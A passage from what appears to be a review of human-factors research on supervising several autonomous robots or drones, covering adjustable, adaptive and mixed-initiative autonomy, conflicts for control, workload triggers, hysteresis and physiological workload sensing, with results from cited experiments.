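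Hardin and Goodrich give three conditions for mixed initiative to work. First, the supervisor and the agents must be good at different things. In their simulation, people were better at picking promising areas to search, and the agents were better at covering ground systematically. Second, the agents must be able to make progress without waiting for the supervisor. Third, the supervisor must be able to manage many agents efficiently, which means quickly seeing what they are doing and redirecting several at once.

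These conditions are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from one successful experiment and did not test what happens when one is missing. They may explain why running several coding agents is often tiring. A session that stops at its first question does not meet the second condition, and a row of near-identical terminal windows does not meet the third.

### The price of setting levels by hand

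Setting the agents' levels of autonomy herself gives a supervisor one more task, but it may also keep her alert. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reports signs of both effects in an experiment that used a US Air Force simulation. In the simulation, one person supervises several drones, with tasks that include analysing images and detecting changes on the display.

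Each participant completed both adaptive and adjustable trials. In the adaptive trials, the software changed the image task's level of automation based on the participant's performance. In the adjustable trials, the participant could use an on-screen window to choose the level at any time.

With adjustable control, participants did slightly better at detecting changes but took slightly longer on the image task. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing levels keeps people involved and alert to the unexpected, and they take the slower image task as a sign of the extra workload. If these differences hold up elsewhere, adjustable control would suit a flood search, where a supervisor has to notice things nobody planned for, better than a job where the goal is to get through as many images as possible.

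The chosen level depended strongly on personality. Highly extraverted participants picked the highest level, at which the software acted unless they vetoed its recommendation. Less extraverted participants picked a medium level, at which it acted only with their consent. Two supervisors could therefore run the same mission with quite different safeguards because of their personalities. An organisation that uses adjustable control may want to limit which levels supervisors can choose for some tasks.

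Adaptive control has its own bias, toward higher levels of autonomy. In an earlier experiment in the same series, it improved performance compared with a fixed level, and participants preferred it, but the software raised the level more often than it lowered it. At high levels the automation did much of the work, so people tended to perform well and rarely met the criteria for a reduction. They therefore spent more time at the levels where complacency is most likely. The researchers then made reductions easier to trigger than increases. This kept participants at lower levels, and they still performed better than with a fixed level.

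Good timing may not explain all of the benefit. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) asked whether people do better simply because the level changes now and then, which might renew their attention. The level followed performance in one group and changed after set periods of time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. This is a reason to doubt that basing the changes on performance helped much, but not proof, because the study had only 24 participants and the performance-based group had significantly more changes. The researchers recommend a follow-up that matches participants in pairs, presumably so that both people in a pair get the same changes.

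Frequent changes can leave a supervisor unsure what each agent is allowed to do, whoever makes them. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which people first assigned new jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones to carry them out. Participants were faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. The researchers attribute this to mistakes about which level was in effect, and warn that finely adjusting the automation of individual tasks could cancel out its benefit. If two drones in the valley may choose their own detours and two may not, the supervisor has to keep track of which are which as the levels change.

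A better interface can make adjustable control less of a burden. Ruff and Calhoun also worked on a design that lets a pilot switch between flying a drone by hand, calling a play by voice, and an intermediate mode. In the intermediate mode, the pilot sets the drone's path for the near future by bending a line that extends from its nose on the map. Setting a path typically took less than a minute, and the researchers estimate that it takes 90% less attention than flying it. The estimate relies on hypothetical flying times, so it doesn't establish how many more drones a person could supervise. Nineteen drone operators who saw a demonstration thought the overall approach was promising, but a later test with several drones showed that the interface needed to be more flexible and easier to use.

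Other evidence tends to favour adjustable control. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of US experts, cites a 2021 review in which Calhoun found that adjustable control was generally better than adaptive control for workload, performance and people's preferences, though she had few studies to draw on. The workload finding seems hard to reconcile with the slower image task in the Air Force experiment. One explanation is that the burden of changing the level of autonomy depends on how many steps the change takes and how busy the person already is.

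Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of automation whose level changes during the work, and found lower workload and moderately better performance than with fixed automation or manual control. The pooled results don't show who should make the changes, because they combine systems in which the software changes the level with systems in which the person does. Johnson also describes comparative experiments in which people under high stress were more active and more confident when they controlled the level themselves. When the system changed the level based on their performance, they sometimes reported more fatigue and anxiety, probably because they saw each takeover as a sign that they were doing badly.

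### Sharing control of one robot

If supervisors are sometimes too busy to change levels and software sometimes changes them badly, it seems sensible to let each make up for the other. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, tested this with one robot that had two levels of autonomy. The operator either steered it with a joypad or clicked a point on the map, and the robot found its own way there.

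With adjustable control, only the operator could switch between the two, by pressing a button. With mixed initiative, a program called a control switcher could do so too. The switcher continually calculated how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal under ideal conditions and subtracted its actual speed. To avoid reacting to every brief stop, it smoothed this error over time:

*E*ₜ = 0.06*e*ₜ + 0.94*E*ₜ₋₁

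Here *e*ₜ is the latest error and *E*ₜ the smoothed one. When the smoothed error reached roughly 0.07 metres a second, the program changed the level, whatever the current level was. The largest possible error was 0.1 metres a second, so a robot that had been moving well and then stopped completely would reach the threshold after 20 readings. The program did not change the level if the robot was reversing, because someone was probably trying to free it.

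Chiou and colleagues chose these values by replaying an earlier experiment in which only the operators could switch, and finding the settings that best matched the times when the operators switched. The switcher therefore approximates a typical operator's judgment of when things are going badly.

The first experiment used a simulated robot, which 16 people drove through a maze-like course and back. Sensor noise disrupted the robot's own navigation in one area. In another, the operator had to compare pictures of rotated objects while the robot was on the move. A third arrangement let only the switcher change the level, which makes it a form of adaptive autonomy. The second experiment used a real robot in a university building, where 12 people looked for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims. These are the average results per trial:

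| Robot | Who could change the level | Driving time | NASA-TLX | Changes of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Operator | 419 s | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Simulated | Switcher | 392 s | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Simulated | Either | 374 s | 33.2 | 13.6 |
| Real | Nobody (joypad only) | 366 s | 38.9 | None |
| Real | Operator | 328 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Real | Either | 350 s | 29.9 | 15.1 |

With the simulated robot, mixed initiative was significantly faster than either the operator or the switcher alone, and people found it less demanding than doing all the switching themselves. But they had completed the operator-only trials seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the gain. The comparison with the switcher alone is fairer because the researchers varied the order of the mixed-initiative and switcher-only trials, although participants had already practised switching in the earlier experiment.

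The switcher made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes under mixed initiative. It may have helped partly by reassuring participants. One said that even a completely neglected robot would at least "do something meaningful", which would have made it easier to concentrate on the pictures.

The advantage did not carry over to the real robot. Mixed initiative averaged 22 seconds slower than adjustable control, though the difference was not significant. Only adjustable control was significantly faster than steering by joypad throughout. The researchers had rotated the order of all three arrangements, so practice did not bias the comparison this time. With 12 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in either direction, but it does not support the idea that mixed initiative is better.

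### Conflicts for control

Chiou and colleagues attribute the weaker result mainly to conflicts for control, in which the person and the system keep reversing each other's changes. Suppose an operator drives the robot to the middle of an office, its official goal, and then moves closer to a hazard sign to read it. The switcher detects no progress towards the goal and makes the robot drive itself. She takes back control to finish reading, but the error from the lack of progress builds up again and the switcher intervenes once more.

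The numbers of changes fit this account. With the real robot, there were six more changes per trial under mixed initiative than under adjustable control. The switcher made 3.4 of them, so operators must have made about 2.6 more than when they were in sole charge, as one would expect if they reversed many of the switcher's changes. Trials in which the switcher intervened more often also took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflicts may have wasted time, or the switcher may have intervened more often for people who were already struggling.

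Such conflicts can arise without either side malfunctioning. The switcher correctly detected that the robot had stopped making progress towards its goal, but the operator was right that reading the sign mattered more. Participants generally trusted the switcher, but some found it intrusive and felt they could not drive freely.

An experiment with one robot can show how such conflicts arise, and that they arise even when the system's interventions are often sensible, but not how often they would happen with many robots or how much harm they would do. An operator with a single robot quickly notices when it starts to drive itself, and can press the button. A supervisor with four drones may be looking at a different one when the change happens. The unwanted change then stands, perhaps for minutes, and the record contains no conflict. A low number of reversals in a multi-agent system is therefore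 poor evidence that the supervisor agrees with what the software is doing.

A supervisor with more robots also neglects them more, so a switcher would more often find one that really is idle and could use its help. But if each of four robots changed level as often as the switcher changed the real one, the supervisor would face a change roughly every 25 seconds. Individual disagreements matter less with 200 searchers. Hardin and Goodrich's participants often overrode a searcher's choice of area. This wasted travel time, but the rest of the team carried on.

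One possible remedy is to announce changes. In the simulation, the switcher announced each change with an aircraft's engine-failure alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen. The real robot used the same software and interface, yet the conflicts still occurred. From an alarm, the operator learns that control has changed, but not why. Chiou and colleagues suggest giving the reason too, and Johnson reports that people lost trust in a system that changed too often or for no clear reason. A message such as "no progress for ten seconds" would at least let the operator see that the switcher had misinterpreted her actions. But even good explanations take time to read, so with several agents, brief announcements would probably suit routine changes better.

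A lockout period prevents the system from reversing a change for a set time. The switcher had a lockout of a couple of seconds, because it restarted its error calculation after every change. This did not prevent the conflicts, which unfolded over a longer time. If an operator needs 20 seconds to read a sign, a two-second lockout is too short. A one-minute lockout would give her enough time, but if she turned to another task straight after taking control, the robot might stand still for most of that minute.

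Ending the lockout when the work is done may work better. In Hardin and Goodrich's mixed arrangement, a searcher that the participant had sent to an area finished sweeping it before choosing another. Similarly, an order to inspect a roof could keep the lockout in place for a drone in the valley until the supervisor closes the picture or stops touching the controls for several seconds.

This would still leave the system without information about what the operator is trying to do, which Chiou and colleagues see as the main cause of the conflicts. They propose software that predicts her intentions, so that moving towards a sign would count as progress towards a new goal. A simpler solution is to make the official goal easy to change, although a busy operator may forget to change it. They also suggest letting the operator and the switcher negotiate, so that she can refuse to give up control mid-manoeuvre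 and the switcher can insist in a critical situation.

Neither side had the final say over the real robot, so the rules provided no way to end a disagreement. The most direct remedy is to let the person decide. Once she has reversed a change, the system may propose it again but may not make it. Johnson's findings also support using systems that people can override quickly.

A person can use her final say only if she can respond. Chiou and colleagues point out that a switcher is particularly useful when the connection fails or something incapacitates the operator. Sometimes there is also no time to ask, and the National Academies cite a US Air Force system that takes over a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. People credit the system with saving several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. For the drones in the valley, a reasonable rule would let the supervisor's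 decision stand unless a drone is about to crash or has lost contact with her. In an emergency the drone could climb over a power line without her consent, but it should then return control to her instead of choosing the rest of its route.

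## Adapting to the task and the environment

The control switcher that Chiou and colleagues tested changed a robot's level of autonomy only when the robot was making too little progress, so it intervened even when the operator had stopped on purpose to read a sign. Software that adapts during a mission needs more information than the robot's progress, and a way to find out whether its last change helped.

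### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system repeats five steps: it measures something, estimates what the measurement means, decides whether to act, makes a change and checks the result. Suppose the four drones over the flooded valley are sending pictures of possible survivors faster than the supervisor can look at them. One pass through the loop might go like this:

1. Measure: the software counts nine unopened pictures, the oldest of which has waited two minutes.
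2. Estimate: the supervisor may be falling behind, or she may be ignoring nine pictures of the same roof. The pictures come from nine different places, so she is probably overloaded.
3. Decide: the software's rule is to help when more than eight places are waiting.
4. Change: it moves the likeliest survivors to the top, filters out any repeat pictures and tells her that it has done so.
5. Check: three minutes later it counts again. If the pile has not shrunk, it undoes the change or tries another.

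The last step, checking whether a change helped, is easy to leave out. According to *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022), conventional adaptive systems return to their default setting when the trigger stops, although a change that suited the situation at first may no longer suit it later. More automation can also create work. In one of the Air Force simulations that Ruff and Calhoun describe, people took longer to plan routes when automation was high because they spent time checking the suggestions of imperfect software. A system that raised the level of automation to save time, without checking the result, would have left them slower.

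### What the system can change

The software can change who does a task, for example by letting the drones sort their own pictures. It can change how much an agent decides, so that a drone in fog picks its own detour instead of proposing one. It can also rearrange the display, or slow the arrival of work by holding back minor questions or making the drones fly more slowly. Slowing the work delays a search for survivors, but it leaves every decision with the supervisor.

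Automation that helps people with information seems safer than automation that helps them with decisions. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes a simulation by Rovira and others in which people chose an enemy unit to attack and a friendly unit to attack it with. One version of the software only listed the possible pairings with facts such as distances. Other versions ranked the pairings, offered the best three or recommended one.

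When the software was right, recommendations improved people's choices more than the plain list did. When it was wrong, people's accuracy fell sharply with every kind of recommendation but not with the list. The drop was larger when the software was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, because people relied more on the more accurate software. When a supervisor is overloaded, the software should therefore probably start by gathering and sorting more information, and take over decisions only if that isn't enough.

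Adaptation can also give work back to the person. Miller (2013), in *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, summarises an early experiment in which people took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes and then returned it to the machine. The experiment found that changing who does the task can help people notice when the automation fails.

### What can trigger a change

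The simplest trigger is a critical event. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, give the example of an aircraft that activates all its defences when a certain kind of attack begins. An event trigger can act at once, and the supervisor can learn the rule beforehand. But the designers have to foresee the event, so a system designed to respond only to fog and low batteries won't respond to a burst dam. The trigger also doesn't depend on how the supervisor is coping, so it may take work away from someone who was managing well.

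A performance trigger responds to measures of how well the supervisor is doing, such as how quickly she opens pictures or how many map changes she notices. It can adapt to a slow day or an unusually able person. Its main weakness is that it reacts only after harm has begun. If help arrives only after she has overlooked three pictures, one of them may show a family on a roof. Performance can also stay good until shortly before it collapses, because people under pressure try harder at first.

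With a model of expected workload, the software can act earlier. Suppose the next five minutes will probably bring 12 pictures at 10 seconds each, three new routes at 45 seconds each and two questions at 15 seconds each. That is 285 seconds of work in 300, so the supervisor would be busy 95% of the time, well above the 70% at which performance dropped in the studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite. Before the busy period starts, the software could postpone the questions and let the drones plan their own routes.

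The model's accuracy depends on its estimates, and it doesn't account for differences between supervisors. A supervisor who needs a third less time for each task would be busy 63% of the time and would need no help. How much workload a system should allow before it steps in also depends on the task. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Rusnock and others on this limit. A higher limit meant more work, but it improved situation awareness only in some tasks.

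The trigger can also come from the agents. A drone might hand picture sorting back to the supervisor when its software has low confidence in most of its labels, and a coding agent might stop after failing the same test three times. Such triggers usually add to the supervisor's work when the mission is already going badly. If fog causes this on all four drones, she gets four extra jobs at once. These triggers also miss mistakes made with high confidence, since a coding agent whose wrong code passes every test won't stop.

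Designers can combine these triggers with each other or with physiological measurements such as heart rate. Combining them can cover some of the gaps. For example, a system can use a forecast to prepare help and the supervisor's actual performance to decide whether to offer it. But a combination also makes the system's behaviour harder for the supervisor to predict. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that critics have made this objection to adaptive automation in general.

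### Why one threshold makes a system switch back and forth

When software helps a supervisor, it often removes the evidence that she needs help. Suppose drones send her 5 pictures a minute and she can check only 4, so the pile of unopened pictures grows by one a minute. The software counts the pile once a minute and filters out repeats only while more than 6 pictures are waiting. Filtering reduces the flow to 3 pictures a minute, so the pile shrinks by one a minute until the filter turns off and the pile starts growing again.

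The filter turns on when 7 pictures are waiting and off when there are 6. If the queue alternates between 6 and 7 every minute, the filter will switch 60 times an hour, although neither the drones nor the supervisor has changed anything.

Using two thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, makes the system switch less often. If the filter starts when the pile reaches 8 pictures and stops when it falls to 3, the pile takes five minutes to shrink and five to grow back, so the system switches 12 times an hour. The time between switches is the gap between the thresholds divided by the rate at which the measurement changes, here 5 pictures divided by 1 picture a minute.

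A minimum dwell time, which blocks further changes for a set period after each one, has a similar effect. With the single threshold of 6 and a dwell time of five minutes, the filter starts at 7 pictures, runs until 2 are left, and stays off until there are 7 again. That is also 12 changes an hour. However, the situation can worsen during the wait. If a drone reaches a crowded village just after the filter stops, and the pile then grows by 7 a minute, 35 more pictures will build up before the filter can restart. It is safer to let help start at any time and apply the dwell time only to withdrawing it.

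Neither remedy deals with the underlying cause. A better trigger would be the rate at which the drones take pictures, which the filter does not affect. As long as they take 5 a minute and the supervisor can check only 4, she needs the filter, however short the pile of unchecked pictures is.

Changing the level of automation can also temporarily reduce the operator's performance, according to *What to Automate* (2013). If the supervisor needs ten seconds to notice and adjust to each change, 60 changes an hour would take up ten minutes and 12 would take up two. She would lose more time if she supervised several drones whose levels changed separately.

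### A performance trigger with a running tally

Miller tested a trigger with two thresholds for changing the level of automation in the Air Force simulation of several drones. Each task that took a person longer than an expected range added 1 to a running tally, each one that took less time subtracted 1, and the others left it unchanged. The tally started at 2 and returned to 2 after each change in the level of automation, which went up when the tally reached 5 and down when it reached 0. It therefore took at least three slow tasks to raise the level and at least two fast ones to lower it.

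The level affected only one task, counting green diamonds on an image. At the lowest level, people chose among eight answers. At the middle level, the software marked its suggestion. At the highest level, people could only accept or reject the suggestion, and the software accepted it automatically if they had not responded after 20 seconds.

In an earlier experiment with this kind of trigger, one participant kept the level low by quickly clicking warning lights, an easy task. The tally indicated good performance while more important work suffered. Miller therefore gave 16 of her 32 participants a weighted version, in which an unidentified aircraft on the map counted 5 and a warning light counted 1. The weighted tally started at 4 and changed the level when it reached 0 or 8.

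The weights made the system less steady. In each 15-minute trial, the level changed about seven to nine times with the weighted tally and about four times without weights. One reason is that a single aircraft could move the weighted tally from 4 past either threshold, so one odd result could change the level. To prevent this, the gap between the thresholds has to be wide compared with the largest step that one event can cause.

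The expected range was also too slow for these people. It was 6 to 9 seconds, taken from earlier trials, but they typically noticed the aircraft in about 4 seconds. An ordinary response therefore counted as fast and lowered the level. This may help explain why the group with the weighted tally spent 76% of its time at the lowest level, compared with 64% for the other group, although the difference was not significant.

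The two groups did equally well on the images. People with the weighted tally were significantly less surprised by what the automation did, which is an advantage if they have to work with it for long. But in both groups, answers at the lowest level were right only about 62% of the time, compared with 86% at the highest. The trigger used completion times, not accuracy, so wrong answers did not in themselves raise the level. People's own performance determined their level, rather than random assignment, so these figures do not measure the effect of the levels exactly, but they suggest that keeping people involved considerably reduced accuracy.

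### Help for people who miss changes

The best-known experiment on adaptive help for supervisors of several vehicles used a different measure of performance. Parasuraman and colleagues had people supervise one drone and one ground vehicle in simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. The drone found possible targets, and the person had six seconds to identify each one. The ground vehicle stopped seven times, each time until the person looked at an area of interest or dealt with an obstacle. Meanwhile, people answered radio calls addressed to them and questions about the situation, such as whether a certain sector contained enemy troops.

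Participants also had to press the space bar whenever an icon on the map jumped to a new position. People often overlook such changes. In a preliminary experiment without automation, 16 people noticed 35% of the jumps while working with the drone, but only 13% when the ground vehicle's status bar flashed at the same moment.

Sixteen other young adults took part in the main experiment. Each completed 12 missions, four in each of three conditions. In the *manual* condition, they did everything themselves. In the *static* condition, software took over finding and identifying the drone's targets halfway through the mission. In the *adaptive* condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four jumps. Participants still had to monitor the software's results because they needed to know where the enemy was. Radio traffic was harder in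 half of the missions, where only 4 of the 20 calls were for the participant, compared with 16 of 20 in the other half.

The results below are for the second half of the missions, except for workload, which participants rated once after each mission:

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon jumps noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation questions answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
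| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |
| Time to answer a radio call | 1.51 s | 1.48 s | 1.27 s |

Both kinds of help were clearly better than working by hand on the first three measures. Adaptive help was significantly better than static help on these measures, except for the situation questions (only two in each half). People noticed 35% more jumps with adaptive help than with static help, though the paper gives 54% at one point. Neither kind of help made a significant difference to how people handled the ground vehicle. The researchers had expected adaptive help to matter more when the radio traffic was harder, but they found no significant evidence that it did.

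Help had a convincing advantage over no help, but the advantage of adaptive over static help is puzzling because the two were nearly always the same. The trigger fired in all but 4 of the 64 adaptive missions, and those 4 all had easy radio traffic. In the other 60, people got the same software at the same moment as in the static condition. If the software had worked equally well in both conditions, people would have had to notice an impossible 281% of the jumps in the 4 remaining missions to produce the reported average.

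Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the difference to the adaptation, which gives help only to those who need it. That explanation can't account for a difference between missions in which everybody got help. The order of the missions, or something participants knew or guessed about the conditions, might have contributed. The result should not count as evidence that timing help by performance is better than giving it at a fixed time.

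The threshold explains why the trigger fired so often. Average detection in the preliminary experiment was below 44% in every condition, so a cutoff of 50% was bound to catch almost everyone. A lower cutoff would have separated people more, but four jumps are too few to do this reliably. Even with the 50% cutoff, someone who notices 60% of jumps in the long run has an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two out of four and getting help. Someone who notices only 30% has a 35% chance of noticing at least two and getting none. (This assumes that the jumps are independent.)

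The researchers also did not analyse target identification after the software took over, so the experiment does not show how well people monitored it. In the valley, a supervisor who noticed more changes on the map but missed a survivor the software had rejected would not be doing better.

### Changing with performance or with the clock

An adaptive condition usually differs from a fixed one in two ways: the level of automation changes, and the changes follow the supervisor's performance. If the benefit comes only from the changes themselves, a simple timer would work as well as an elaborate trigger based on performance.

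Ruff and colleagues found no significant difference between a timer and a performance trigger in their 2013 experiment. Studies that compare an adaptive system only with a fixed level need a control like the timer to show whether any benefit comes from the trigger.

But the null result doesn't show that timing is irrelevant. If the 24 participants were split evenly, a simple comparison of the two groups would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations or more. With a difference that large, an average person in the better group would outperform almost nine in ten people in the other. The study could therefore have missed a smaller benefit that would still be worth having in a rescue.

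The performance group had more changes, and the extra interruptions could also have hidden a benefit from well-timed changes. Comparing the two groups cannot show whether either did better than people at a fixed level.

Ruff and colleagues recommend a follow-up with a yoked design, in which people are paired and one person's performance sets the changes for both. Any remaining difference between the two would come from how well the changes fit the person. If both did equally well, designers could drop the performance trigger and use a schedule that supervisors can learn.

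### What the system needs to know

A single measurement can indicate a problem without identifying its cause. If drones are finding fewer survivors, the supervisor may be overloaded, the drones may be struggling in the wind, or there may be fewer survivors left to find. The first two cases call for opposite changes, and the third calls for none.

The MICAH framework, which *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* sets out for one person working with a swarm, therefore combines five kinds of information. The name stands for mission, interaction, complexity, automation and human. The paper's example is a search after an earthquake, in which a swarm of ground vehicles brings victims to collection points:

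| Kind of information | Measurement in the example | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Victims collected, time for each part of the work | Whether anything is wrong |
| Interaction | Change in performance after the person steps in | Whether human help works |
| Complexity | Requests for help from the swarm | Which tasks create the person's workload |
| Automation | Collisions, vehicles that stray from the group | Whether the swarm is struggling |
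| Human | Workload | Whether the person can take on more |

At first, the person chooses where to search and identifies victims in pictures, while the swarm plans its own paths. When the swarm enters a narrow corridor full of obstacles, the number of victims collected falls, which is a sign of a problem. A rise in collisions, strays and requests for help suggests that the problem is with the swarm. The system hands path planning to the person and shows the vehicles individually on the display. Performance improves, so the system keeps this arrangement. Once the swarm is through the corridor, the person's workload passes its limit and the system returns path planning to the swarm.

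The example avoids a conflict because the overload comes after the corridor. If it came halfway through, the collisions would be a reason to leave path planning with the person, but the workload would be a reason to take it away. A system that followed whichever signal was stronger could switch back and forth, as a system with a single threshold can. More information doesn't settle such a conflict, so the designer has to decide in advance what to sacrifice. The best choice may be to stop the vehicles until the person has caught up.

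The system also has to wait before it evaluates a change. A swarm needs time to settle after an instruction, and a new instruction before then can make matters worse. People may also need up to seven seconds to regain their understanding of a task after switching back to it. If the system checks after five seconds, it could therefore reject a change that was about to work.

Writing the rules by hand soon becomes unmanageable. If each of the five kinds of information can be low, medium or high, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The paper suggests that the software could learn from simulated missions instead, although rules are easier to explain to the people who work with them. A simulation would also need a realistic model of how an overloaded supervisor behaves, which is hard to build.

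The framework was still untested when the paper appeared. The planned evaluation would start with a fixed division of tasks and add one kind of information at a time to see how much each improves performance. This would be useful to know because each added measurement can fail or mislead. Mission results and collisions are fairly easy to record, but a person's workload is much harder to measure while they are working.

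## Adapting to the supervisor's mental state

A supervisor who mostly watches does little that shows how she is coping. She may press a button once a minute whether she is bored, comfortable or struggling to keep track of four drones over the flooded valley. Her mistakes are ambiguous too, since both overload and boredom can cause them. Sensors on her body detect mental effort without relying on her clicks, but they also respond to many other things, so a system that adapts to their readings has to expect frequent errors.

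### What the signals indicate

| Signal | What it indicates about workload | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Pupils widen with mental effort | Mainly light, but also fear and excitement |
| Gaze | Which drone or display she is looking at | Flashing icons, habit, the layout of the screen |
| Heart-rate variability | The time between heartbeats usually varies less under load | Movement, breathing, stress |
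| EEG | The mix of slow and fast brain waves shifts with engagement | Blinks, muscle activity, drowsiness |
| Speech | Rate, loudness and pitch indicate how much talking adds to the load | Background noise, emotion, personal manner |

Light affects the pupil much more than thinking does. Aygun, Fu and colleagues, in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*, remove its effect with a short calibration. The person puts on a virtual-reality headset and looks at a black screen for ten seconds, and then the screen brightens to white in 18 steps. A cubic curve fitted to the measurements gives the pupil size to expect at any brightness. During the work, the software subtracts the expected size from the measured one, smooths the difference, squares it and smooths it again. Workload counts as high if the result exceeds this threshold at any point in the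 last 30 seconds:

threshold = mean + 2 × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation come from a five-minute practice trial, so each person has their own threshold. Squaring makes large differences stand out, but it also means a pupil much narrower than expected would count as effort, which seems unintended.

Gaze shows where a person is looking, but not whether she has noticed what is there. In *attentional tunnelling*, someone concentrates so hard on one task that she misses even obvious changes elsewhere.

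EEG needs more equipment and more cleaning up. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, calculated an engagement index from electrodes at four places on the scalp:

engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Each term is the signal strength in one frequency band: theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz) or beta (13 to 22 Hz). The software ignored any stretch of about 2.5 seconds in which the voltage was implausibly high for more than a quarter of the time. Engagement is also different from overload, so a supervisor who is happily absorbed in her work might score as high as one who is falling behind.

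### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose the supervisor is overloaded 10% of the time, and a detector raises an alarm in 85% of checks when she is overloaded (its sensitivity) and in 15% of checks when she isn't (its false-alarm rate). Out of 1,000 checks, she is overloaded in 100, which produce 85 alarms. The other 900 produce 135 false alarms. Only 85 of the 220 alarms, or about 39%, are correct.

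If the detector ran every 30 seconds, it would raise 26 alarms an hour, 16 of them false. If each alarm changed what the drones were allowed to do, the supervisor would spend much of her time adjusting to help she didn't need.

The software could wait for two alarms in a row before adapting. If errors were independent, 78% of these double alarms would be right, but the software would miss 28% of overloaded periods instead of 15%. Errors are often not independent, though. If the supervisor's pupils have widened because a picture shows someone drowning, they will probably still be wide at the next check.

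Another option is to base the response on the probability of overload. Under the threshold rule for acting with uncertain information, a 39% chance of overload justifies help only if unneeded help does less than about 0.63 times the harm of withholding needed help. Moving the most likely survivors to the top of the list probably meets this condition, but redirecting a drone without asking the supervisor probably doesn't.

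The detector is much more reliable when it doesn't raise an alarm. The supervisor is overloaded in only 15 of the 780 checks without an alarm, or about 2%. So the detector may be more useful for choosing a good moment to ask her a minor question than for deciding when to take over her work.

### Estimating which kind of workload is high

Overload can have several causes. If the supervisor is talking to the boat crew by radio while drones sound alarms, showing the alarms on the screen might make it easier to hear, but letting the drones plan their own routes won't. *SAHRTA* (Heard, Fortune and Adams, 2020) therefore estimates five components of workload: cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech.

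SAHRTA's sensors record the person's heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing and posture, the rate, loudness and pitch of their speech, and the surrounding noise level. Every five seconds, the software calculates the average, variability and trend of each signal over the last 30 seconds. A separate neural network estimates each component of workload from the relevant signals and what is known about the workload of the current task. The software adds these estimates together and classes the total as underload, normal load or overload.

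Another network takes the last three sets of estimates and predicts the person's overall performance one minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the prediction falls below 0.70, or the last three overall estimates indicate overload, the software automates every task the person isn't working on. It hands the tasks back if the prediction exceeds 0.85 or the last three overall estimates indicate underload. The gap between 0.70 and 0.85 helps prevent rapid switching. Requiring three estimates helps less than it might seem, because neighbouring estimates share 25 of their 30 seconds of data.

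The components determine how the system communicates. It uses a visual signal unless the person's visual channel is overloaded. In that case, it uses a sound if their hearing and speech are free, and otherwise waits five seconds before using a visual signal. These rules are fixed. The network predicts the person's overall performance, but not how a particular change would affect each component.

In a pilot study, 18 people spent 52.5 minutes walking between separate screens to do four tasks from a NASA flight simulation: tracking a target, watching gauges, managing fuel and answering radio calls. Ten had no adaptation, and the other eight each tried two adaptive versions, one in each half of the trial. During overload, participants without adaptation rated their workload significantly higher than those with it (18.7 versus 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30). The two groups' NASA-TLX scores for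 the whole trial were practically identical.

Average performance during overload was 0.56 without adaptation, 0.77 when the system automated tasks, 0.72 when it changed how it communicated and 0.66 when it did both. The benefits of two kinds of help may therefore not add up, although people had different tasks in some versions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The fairest comparison is between no adaptation and changed communication, because the tasks were the same. But part of that gain came from letting people change radio settings by voice, and the software assumed that whatever they said was correct. The study also had no group that received the same help at fixed or random times, so it doesn't show that measuring workload was necessary.

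### Finding the task that causes the load

*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an associate system that starts from the crew's tasks rather than from physiological measurements. Axel Schulte's group in Munich developed it for military helicopters in which the commander directs several drones while the other pilot flies. Brand and Schulte argue that a system can't help with the task causing high workload if it detects only that workload is high.

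The system has a model of every task the crew may have to do, with eight numbers per task for the demand on different mental resources, such as seeing where things are, reading, listening, or using the hands. It works out which tasks each pilot is doing from button presses, speech and eye movements. It then combines the demands of those tasks and adds a penalty for tasks that compete for the same resource. For example, steering through a difficult take-off and finding the helicopter on a map both need the eyes and spatial thinking.

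The system also breaks the mission plan into small tasks, places them on a timeline and calculates the demand ahead of time. It considers stepping in if it predicts a peak, if someone has neglected a planned task, or if a critical event occurs, such as a threat to a drone. It then follows these rules:

- If the crew are already dealing with the problem, it leaves them alone.
- If they aren't but could manage it on top of their other work, it points the problem out.
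- If it would be too much for them, it simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button or by raising the level of automation.
- If they can't manage it and the risk is high, it does the task itself and announces this aloud.

In one simulated flight, a pilot took off in a heavily loaded helicopter with enemy troops approaching. He was steering and checking the map, and had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the electronic defences. The system completed the checklist for him. He rated the timing of this intervention 6 out of 7.

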